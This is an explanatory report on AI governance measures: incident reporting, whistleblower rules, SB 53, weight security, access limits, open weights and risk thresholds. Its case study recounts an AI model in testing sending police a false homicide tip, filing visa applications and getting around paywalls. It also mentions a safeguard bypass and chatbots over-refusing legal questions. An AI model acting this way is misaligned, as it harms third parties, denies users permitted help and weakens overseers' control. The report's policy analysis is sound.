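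An incident reporting system limited to severe harm misses most of the incidents a regulator could learn from. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, a regulator that asked only about major harm would hear of fewer than ten in every 1,000. It would miss the 820 harmless incidents, which could show which safeguards were close to failing. But a regulator that asked for every incident could receive more complaints about wrong answers than it could handle.

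A short reporting deadline gets a warning out quickly, but a company may need weeks to work out what happened. Wei and Heim suggest a brief first report of a severe incident, which the company can correct later. Keeping reports confidential can encourage people to file them, but it makes it harder for the public to tell whether anyone acted on them. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not demand the reports.

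Wei and Heim did not compare the benefits of incident reporting with its costs, so their study is better evidence about how to build a reporting system than about whether to have one.

### Public complaints or confidential warnings

Rights groups generally want public reports of harm to individuals. In 2021 more than 100 organisations led by European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, asked the EU to let people harmed by AI complain to national authorities, which the AI Act now allows. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, has studied how communities could report harmful algorithms. Volunteers also maintain public databases of AI incidents, and Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors to the best-known database come from civil society.

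Security bodies' positions on incident reporting are harder to determine. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a playbook for companies to share information about AI security incidents voluntarily, with legal protection against public disclosure. That year's federal AI Action Plan also dealt mainly with security incidents. But in 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed a system combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports.

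The White House went further in October 2026, when its Super Intelligence Force announced that reporting and fixing incidents was "not optional", according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The force, whose leaders include the Director of National Intelligence and a Pentagon under secretary, also told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the public. A body concerned with national security was therefore asking for openness as well as confidential warnings.

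AI companies have mostly supported voluntary reporting. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This helps the companies learn but gives the public and regulators no right to see the information. Anthropic also backed a legal duty to report by endorsing SB 53.

California's system is closer to the confidential model. Any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that officials can share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly anonymised summary, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers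 Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

Someone denied a loan by a biased AI system could not use this channel, because the harm would not count as a critical safety incident. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers both rights and safety, but most of the US reporting systems that Wei and Heim studied do not accept reports about both. Rights groups and security bodies can therefore both support "incident reporting" while asking for systems that would collect almost entirely different reports.

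### Protecting employees who speak up

A whistleblower law must specify whom it protects, what they may disclose and to whom, and what happens if their employer retaliates. Many existing laws cover only reports of illegal conduct. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that this was not enough, because many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. For example, an engineer who thinks a company is skipping important tests may not be protected for reporting it if no law requires those tests.

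SB 53 covers part of this gap. It protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people at the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue.

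The main weakness is that this protection depends on the employee's job. A salesperson who learned by chance that the company had hidden a dangerous test result would not have it, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect them if they reported lawbreaking.

Some civil society groups want legal protection for whistleblowers. The California Legislature's *SB 53* analysis lists three sponsors: Economic Security California Action, which works on economic inequality; Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on present and catastrophic AI harms; and the Secure AI Project. The National Whistleblower Center supports a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025. These groups belong on the top level of the scale, but they are not the civil rights organisations that dominate the debate on bias audits.

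Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 puts it on the same level. In May 2024, OpenAI released former staff from terms under which they could lose valuable shares if they criticised the company, but it acted under pressure, after journalists revealed the terms. That is voluntary support at best, and OpenAI had a damaged reputation to repair.

The security community has no clear position on whistleblower protection for AI employees. State channels would also be of little use for reporting classified information, a problem that other groups do not face. For example, an employee who learned in a classified test that a model could help design a nuclear weapon could not lawfully give the details to a state attorney general without clearance.

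### Risk oversight inside companies

Whistleblowers are most useful when ordinary management has failed. Companies in finance and other risky industries usually divide risk management among several roles. A chief risk officer runs the process for finding and reducing risks. An internal audit team checks whether the process works, and ideally reports to the board so that executives cannot suppress its findings. A board risk committee reviews the evidence and challenges the executives.

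If a company required staff to monitor every test with internet access, the chief risk officer would make sure that each team knew the rule and had the tools to follow it. Internal auditors might pick 100 tests at random and find eight that nobody had monitored. The risk committee could then ask why, and refuse to approve more tests until managers fixed the problem.

Industry support is fairly broad, though mostly voluntary. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), all six companies that signed the September 2026 White House accord, including Anthropic and Nvidia, promised board oversight. The EU's Code of Practice is more specific. Its signatories assign responsibility for managing, monitoring and overseeing systemic risks, and it suggests a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and a head of internal audit as options. Some companies had already created similar structures.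 In September 2024, for example, OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay a model's release.

RAND researchers support the general idea. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) suggest that frontier developers keep separate AI risk functions and formal channels for escalating concerns. They suggest less for smaller companies, starting with a named executive in charge. Their proposals cover what companies can do under existing law, so they belong at the voluntary level.

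Rights groups have asked for much less here. AI Now and its allies believe the public should not have to trust companies to police themselves, so they are unlikely to prioritize a company's own committee. One exception is the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US trade unions, which in 2024 asked Amazon's shareholders to support a board committee on the human rights risks of AI. The shareholders voted the proposal down.

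SB 53 does little to strengthen these structures. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that developers' safety frameworks must specify their internal governance. But the law does not require a risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team, so a company could comply by accurately describing a weak arrangement. The 2023 panel did not treat these structures as a priority either.

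### What California kept and dropped

California offers a rough test of which measures a governor will sign into law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed Wiener's SB 53 exactly a year later. Between the two decisions, Newsom convened a group of experts who recommended transparency and incident reporting, among other measures. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #63* calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

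New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act (final form) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
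| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, and some contractors and advisers | Employees who work on safety risks | No new protection |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

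The fines show how much weaker the later laws are. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the maximum under SB 1047 would have been

10% × $100 million = $10 million

for a first serious violation, ten times the limit in SB 53. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, for whom $1 million is less than 0.2% of revenue.

SB 53 kept SB 1047's incident reporting requirement but narrowed it. SB 1047 would have covered events that clearly increased the risk of critical harm, including the theft of a model. Under SB 53, a theft counts only if it leads to death or injury. The other reportable incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk. If spies stole a frontier model but had not yet hurt anyone with it, SB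 1047 would probably have required a report within three days, while SB 53 probably would not require one.

Positions on the two bills changed less than the bills did:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Did not endorse it; wanted compliance with EU or federal arrangements to count |
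| Meta | Opposed | Called the signed law a positive step |
| California Chamber of Commerce and Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group | Opposed | Opposed |
| Encode and Economic Security California Action | Sponsored | Sponsored |

The Center for AI Safety's political arm also sponsored SB 1047, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Newsom to sign it. SB 53 gave OpenAI part of what it wanted by allowing California to accept equivalent federal incident reports.

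OpenAI and Anthropic made supportive statements when Hochul signed New York's law. But a political campaign group whose backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already said it would spend money to oppose Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the bill. A company's official statements therefore don't always reflect how its leaders use their influence.

California's SB 53 kept the earlier bill's measures on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and dropped its ban on risky releases and its compulsory audits. The measures that stayed had broader backing, but industry consensus cannot explain why SB 53 passed, because trade associations opposed both bills. By 2025 many large developers had promised to publish safety frameworks, and several had signed the EU code, which made SB 53's transparency rules easier to accept.

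Newsom's stated reasons explain little of the difference. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them in risky settings, but SB 53 also focuses on the largest models. SB 53's weaker duties and the advice of his own expert group seem more likely to have changed his mind.

### The false police tip

A 2026 case shows what a narrow definition can leave out. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the test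 instructions banned actions such as creating accounts and making purchases but did not rule out submitting forms.

The police site marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The department learned of it only when Anthropic contacted it on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also describes models exploiting a software flaw and getting around paywalls. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

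In the terms used by Wei and Heim, the tip was a near miss, since it could have wasted detectives' time or thrown suspicion on an innocent person. Few rules would have required Anthropic to report it:

| Rule | Would it have required a report? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not, because there was no death, injury or catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act | No, because it was not yet in force, and it is modelled on California's law |
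| SB 1047, had it become law | Probably not, because the tip did not raise the risk of critical harm |
| EU AI Act | Probably not, because the tip caused no serious harm |
| White House directive of October 2026 | Probably, but officials issued it after the disclosure |

Haiku may also be too small to count as a frontier model under SB 53. California encourages but does not require developers to report critical incidents involving smaller models.

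The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", though 81 days passed between the tip and the call. The White House task force said that Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September. If that includes the tip, and "late September" means the last ten days of the month, then the tip went unnoticed for 65 to 74 days, at least 80% of the delay, and Anthropic took another 7 to 16 days to tell the police.

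A reporting deadline would not have helped in those first weeks, because deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident. If the tip had been reportable, Anthropic might have met California's 15-day limit but would have missed New York's 72-hour limit. A public complaints system would not have helped either, because the police had the tip in their records but had no reason to suspect that an AI model had written it. Employees could not have blown the whistle because nobody had noticed the event.

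Better internal oversight had more chance of catching the false tip. The cybersecurity incident that Anthropic staff found in August dated from January 2026, so the company already knew that incidents could stay hidden for months. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and reported on 9 September that it had found no other incidents as serious. It was looking for break-ins, so it could have missed a false tip. An internal auditor might have asked a broader question, such as whether any test could submit forms to real websites.

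An earlier near miss might have prompted that question. Curi and colleagues report that an Anthropic model submitted a visa application through the US State Department's website in May and another 19 in August. If Anthropic had noticed the first application and blocked form submissions in all its tests, it could have prevented both the July tip and the August applications. It is unclear whether the same kind of test produced all of them, but near-miss reporting is meant to find connections like this.

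The new federal rule would cover such cases, but it has the opposite problem from SB 53. The task force told companies to disclose "incidents involving their models" immediately without saying what counts as an incident. Taken literally, the phrase could include every harmful or invented answer. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the directive as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. Curi and colleagues note that the directive did not explain how the government would enforce it or what penalties companies would face.

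## Securing model weights and limiting who can use a model

A company can fix or withdraw a model after an incident only if it still controls every copy. The expert surveys therefore covered both protecting the files that make up a model and deciding who may use it. AI companies and national security officials largely agree about protecting the files. They disagree about limits on who may use a model, and those limits also worry people concerned about privacy, free speech and concentrated power.

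### What a thief would get

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Training is the expensive part. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

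*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that someone who obtained a model's weights could remove its restrictions and distribute the unrestricted version widely, and that a rival state that obtained them could erase years of technological advantage. People worried about catastrophic misuse care most about the spread of unrestricted models, while security officials care most about losing the technological advantage.

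Weights can also leak without espionage. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Meta shared its LLaMA model with researchers in early 2023, and someone posted it online.

### How much security is enough

In their 2023 survey, Schuett and colleagues found strong support for "adequate measures" against state-sponsored or industrial espionage (M = 1.63), though it is easier to agree with "adequate" security than to say what it would involve. Dual control, which requires at least two people to approve critical decisions such as changes to training data, scored 1.43, and security that grows with a model's capabilities, "eventually matching or exceeding that of intelligence agencies", scored 1.40. These three scores are too close to rank.

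RAND's report is much more specific. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should keep out, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of an added measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers, never on staff laptops |
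| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Even security as good as an intelligence agency's might not be enough, since RAND lists several US agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches.

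The limit on outgoing data at SL4 works because weights are so large. Suppose that a model takes up one terabyte and the hardware lets out 10 kilobytes a second. Copying the model would take

1,000,000,000,000 bytes / 10,000 bytes per second = 100,000,000 seconds,

or about three years. But 10 kilobytes is only about 1,700 English words, so a public chatbot with millions of users would need a far higher limit, which would also help a thief. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful, and others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They also disagreed about whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen or fewer.

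Advanced information security got mixed ratings in the 2024 survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, and the experts' comments suggest why. Several thought it important for keeping malicious users from models that could help with weapons or attacks on infrastructure. One pointed out that it does less to prevent discrimination, which is more likely to come from misuse of a legitimate model. Another called it a "bare minimum". An expert can therefore think every developer should protect its weights and still give security a low score for reducing bias.

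### Who backs weight security

Industry and security specialists have worked on this problem together. RAND interviewed 32 experts, of whom 14 worked at frontier AI companies and six were government national security staff. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025, also brings the two groups together. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges contributions from OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. These contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

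Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts, working for years with up to $1 billion. They would cut the network off from the outside world and keep each group of machines that handles the weights in a single building. Large amounts of data would have to move between buildings on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across distant data centres. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and start with measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. They are unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

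Current practice is well short of this. Stelling and colleagues quote an Anthropic security standard that covers attacks by criminals, corporate spies and employees, as well as untargeted state-backed attacks, which is close to RAND's SL3. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later. Stelling and colleagues gave the company 10% on one of their security criteria because it had set no measurable threshold. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said some developers' weights were still on researchers' laptops, which would fail SL2.

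Companies have a commercial reason to protect their weights, but Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not solve the problem. That seems right for the highest security levels, because a company bears the full burden of slower research, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people.

So far, governments have mostly asked developers to promise to protect model weights or to describe how they do it. In 2023, leading developers promised the White House to invest in protecting unreleased weights. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect theirs, but sets no minimum level of protection. Its civil society sponsors backed this requirement as part of the bill. Otherwise, ethics and rights groups rarely discuss weight theft, so most of them count as "no position found".

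Some of these groups might object to particular security measures. The draft SL5 standard includes intensive monitoring of staff and restrictions on what they can do after leaving, which could discourage whistleblowers. Companies may also face more pressure to monitor employees as they try to protect research ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can pass on some of these ideas in a brief conversation, whereas stealing weights requires transferring a very large file.

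### Checks, filters and staged release

Safety restrictions on use scored 1.80 in 2023, but more specific limits scored lower.

| Measure | What the developer does | Mean in 2023 | Doubts raised in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer (KYC) checks | Verifies who users are before giving access | 1.35 | Invade privacy, exclude some users and do little against states |
| Staged release | Starts with few users and adds more as confidence in safety grows | 1.33 | Attackers can wait, and early access is unequal |
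| Filtering | Checks requests and answers for dangerous content | Not asked separately | May restrict speech, and some harms are hard to define |
| No unsafe open release | Keeps the weights private unless it can show that release is safe | 1.25 | One expert strongly opposed forcing open models to close |

Schuett and colleagues suspect that the specific statements were too general, because the right way to release a model depends on the circumstances. An expert may want identity checks for a model that can design viruses but not for one that corrects spelling.

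The 2024 survey defined know-your-customer (KYC) checks more narrowly, applying them to models with very high potential for misuse or to users who produce large amounts of output. Even so, 9% of the experts considered KYC technically infeasible, more than for any other measure. The checks cannot cover someone who runs an open model at home, and a foreign intelligence agency can use a front company to get around them.

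Developers have adopted KYC anyway for some services. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring government-issued ID from organisations that wanted to use certain models through its API. Digital rights groups have not campaigned much against such checks on powerful AI models, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation has long opposed laws that make people prove their age or identity to use websites. It would have similar reasons to oppose a law requiring ID for general-purpose chatbots.

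Filtering did better, with 51% to 84% of the 2024 experts agreeing that it would reduce risk, depending on the type of risk. It was also one of eight measures that the researchers treated as priorities because they did well against all four types of risk in the survey. Several experts thought it suited risks from weapons and cyberattacks, where dangerous content is easier to define than for bias or harm to democracy.

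The main difficulty is that dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that ten conversations in a million are attempts to make a weapon, and that a filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag

10 × 90% = 9 dangerous conversations

999,990 × 1% ≈ 10,000 harmless ones.

Fewer than one flagged conversation in a thousand would be dangerous. If the company blocks every flagged conversation, it refuses thousands of legitimate questions, many of them probably from biologists and security engineers. Having staff check for real danger first would mean reading thousands of private conversations.

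Free speech advocates add that companies may filter much more than information about weapons. In 2024 the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, tried 140 prompts on controversial but legal subjects and found that leading chatbots refused more than 40% of them. This is a good argument for narrow filters with published rules, but a weaker one against blocking instructions for making a pathogen.

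### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic combined several of these limits. It judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own systems. The scheme, Project Glasswing, began with nearly 50 partners and later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

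Amazon's cloud business, AWS, supported the approach and offered the model to approved customers. In *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), AWS calls the release "deliberately cautious" and explains that companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software got priority because hundreds of millions of people depend on their work.

Critics suspected that Anthropic's caution in releasing Claude Mythos Preview was marketing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the release with OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, which OpenAI said could produce disinformation and spam. Society later adjusted to much stronger models. The article concedes that Anthropic's caution may be justified. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review by the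 research group Epoch AI, gives some support to both sides. It found that the model was much better at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in its ability to find them was unclear.

If the lead was about seven months, a limited release could give defenders a useful head start, but not permanent protection. The limited release also meant that Anthropic chose which organisations got that head start. A hospital or small charity outside the scheme had to rely on its suppliers to fix their products.

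In June, about two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public as a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. The company has kept this two-tier system. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can apply for fuller access through verification programmes, while everyone else uses Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with more safeguards. On one set of scientific tasks, the safeguards reduced the score only from 75.3% to 74.6%. They intervene much more in cybersecurity work.

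This arrangement depends heavily on weight security, because anyone who stole the model could run it without the safeguards and without passing Anthropic's checks.

Anthropic also keeps data from customers' use of Mythos for 30 days by default to look for misuse. It plans to let businesses store their own data and have automated checks run there, which should reduce the loss of privacy.

### The June 2026 directive

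The US government imposed a much cruder limit on 12 June, three days after Fable's release. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employs, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic still cut off everyone to make sure it complied, presumably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality.

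According to the Office of Rep. Liccardo, a warning from Amazon apparently led to the order. Amazon, which had helped distribute Mythos in April, told the government in June that its researchers had found a possible way around Fable's safeguards. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, including the possibility that China could copy its abilities through distillation (training another model on its answers).

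Administration officials defended the order as a response to Anthropic's attitude. One told Fox Business that the company had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously enough. According to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, another called export controls "a last resort", and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, supported the move.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic mainly objected to how the government had used its power, and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set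 out in law.

Many security professionals who defend corporate networks also opposed the order, although senior officials supported it. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported 42 signatures on an open letter, from companies including Adobe, Nvidia and Sophos, and SC Media later reported more than 100. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that defenders needed them to repair old software. Many signatories worked for companies that could benefit from access. But one of them, Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's bug bounty programme, had read the research behind the order and gave a technical account of it.

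Lawyers criticised the procedure. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department probably used a power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The government has often used this power to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but never so broadly. It did not publish the order or its reasons, so other developers could not tell what would make their own models unacceptable. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) contrasts the order, which carried penalties, with the voluntary testing framework the president had announced the same month.

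If Anthropic had run KYC checks on every user in this episode, it could have kept the models available to Americans. But the records from those checks would also have let the government exclude millions of people because of their nationality. This gives rights groups a reason to distrust identity checks even when a company introduces them for safety.

### The argument over open weights

The open letter said that Kimi 2.7, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could do the same kind of code review as Fable. Anyone can download an open model, so its developer cannot filter requests, check users or take it back. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the model is public.

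The core of the case for restricting open release is that it is permanent, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model it released too early. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made this case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), arguing that for some future models the risks of open release may outweigh the benefits.

Supporters of open models reply that closed ones carry risks too. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in a 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that open models prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. He also doubted that closing American models would keep them from China, because Chinese spies could probably steal them. Some rights groups share the worry about concentrated power. In March 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, organised a letter asking the US government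 to protect openness in AI. Researchers can also study an open model without a company's permission, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to anyone.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes the most careful argument for openness. Kapoor and colleagues asked how much risk an open model adds to what people can already do with search engines and existing models, and found too little research to answer this for most kinds of misuse. They look for evidence of added risk, whereas the 2023 survey statement would make a developer show that release is safe.

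Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure the added risk by training the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Its researchers reported that this version still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model and added little to what other open models could do. This supports that release. But the comparison becomes easier to pass with each stronger open model, so a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large one.

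Technical safeguards may narrow the disagreement. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats from a model's training data. The model then resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing knowledge, though it could still use dangerous information in the prompt. The largest models they tested had only 6.9 billion weights, so the method may not work as well on frontier models.

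Positions on access to models have also changed. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, encouraged open models as a way to spread American technology. Less than a year later, the US government restricted foreign access to two closed models.

Kimi weakens the case for a purely American ban. If its abilities are close to those of the best closed models, a ban would mostly move users to Chinese models. The case for delay is stronger when a model is clearly ahead of every open one in a dangerous skill, as Mythos Preview may have been in April. Restricting access for a few months would then give defenders time to fix software before anyone could download an equivalent model.

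## Risk thresholds, pauses and other measures on which the lists differ

Most experts in the surveys also thought a company should stop training a model, or keep it from release, when tests show that it is too dangerous. By late 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for limits on development too, but there was little agreement on who should set them. By contrast, some measures that rights groups or security specialists value highly got low scores from the experts or never appeared in their surveys.

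### How a risk threshold works

A threshold is a limit set in advance, together with the action that follows when a model crosses it. Setting it early means a company decides what is too dangerous before it has paid for a model and announced a launch date. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) distinguished four types of threshold and asked experts whether each should exist, on a scale from -2 to 2. The first two examples below are invented.

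| Type | What it measures | Example | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | How likely and how severe the harm is | A yearly chance above 0.1% of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people | 1.07 |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do, and whether its safeguards are adequate | It can help a beginner make a pathogen, and its filters are easy to bypass | 1.13 |
| Red line | Abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards | It can copy itself without human approval | 1.01 |
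| Training compute threshold | How much computation went into training | More than 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the EU AI Act | 0.28 |

A risk threshold is closest to what people care about, but it needs a reliable estimate of the risk. Parry and colleagues' forecasters disagreed widely about outbreaks, with estimates of 0.005% and 1%. If experts disagreed as widely about a single model, it would meet a limit of 0.1% on the first estimate and exceed it on the second, so the decision would depend on whom the regulator asked.

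Companies mostly use their own capability thresholds instead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The Frontier Model Forum says developers name in advance the abilities that would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon.

In 2024, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* asked experts about a stricter version, in which a regulator or standards body would set the threshold and the company would have to be ready to halt development and deployment immediately after a breach. Between 51% and 78% of the experts agreed that this would reduce risk, depending on the type of risk, and it became one of the survey's eight priority measures. But respondents had to assume that the law required each measure,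 that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them, which removes most of the difficulty of using a threshold.

### When experts would pause

In the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, 47 of the 51 respondents supported pausing development when a model shows "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" and two opposed it, giving a mean score of 1.6. Lab employees supported it less than the others did (1.4 against 1.9), but the difference was not significant.

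The word "sufficiently" let each respondent choose the line. Someone who would stop only for a model that could cause a pandemic, and someone who would stop for one that writes good malware, could both strongly agree. The threshold survey covered pausing in more detail, and support fell as the wording left more to argue about:

| Proposal | M |
|---|---|
| Pause when a model crosses a red line | 1.27 |
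| Pause when it crosses a capability threshold and the company cannot add adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
| Use capability thresholds to decide whether to pause development | 0.50 |

The survey defined a red line as an ability that no safeguard makes acceptable, so the high score for red lines is to be expected. The third proposal was among the most divisive of the survey's 98 statements. Respondents were also split on whether exceeding a *risk* threshold should automatically block a release (M = 0.00), mainly because they doubted that anyone could estimate the risk reliably.

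### The Oxford survey on thresholds

The threshold survey, which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in August 2025, drew on a wider group than the 2023 survey. The researchers invited 379 experts in September and October 2024, 268 of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Academia, the public sector, companies and civil society each made up between a fifth and just over a quarter of the panel.

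Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54). They also wanted governments to be able to enforce thresholds (1.46). They firmly rejected letting companies alone set thresholds (-1.43) and disliked leaving this to governments alone (-0.42). They preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). If a model crossed a threshold, most thought the company should say so publicly (0.81).

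Respondents from companies and other respondents disagreed most about training compute. Company respondents tended to oppose using it to pick out models for closer examination (-0.17), while the others supported this (0.79). Company respondents were also less supportive, by a similar margin, of companies telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33).

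These gaps are consistent with industry being warier of outside oversight, but the evidence is thin. All the company averages that Schuett and colleagues give for this comparison are multiples of one-twelfth, so they may come from only 12 people. Selecting the largest gaps among 98 statements also tends to exaggerate them. The researchers never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, which they acknowledge may have made thresholds seem desirable. Some participants questioned the whole approach in their comments.

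### Registering large training runs

Compute thresholds could let a government learn about a powerful model months before anyone can test it, because a company knows before training starts roughly how much computation it will use. In the 2023 survey, registering large training runs with a government had a mean score of 1.1, with 40 of 51 respondents in favour and five against. Schuett and colleagues suspect that some respondents were unsure which government body would keep the register. The 2024 survey included registration among its 27 measures but not among its eight priorities.

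The EU's AI Act already presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and it requires the developer to notify the European Commission. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

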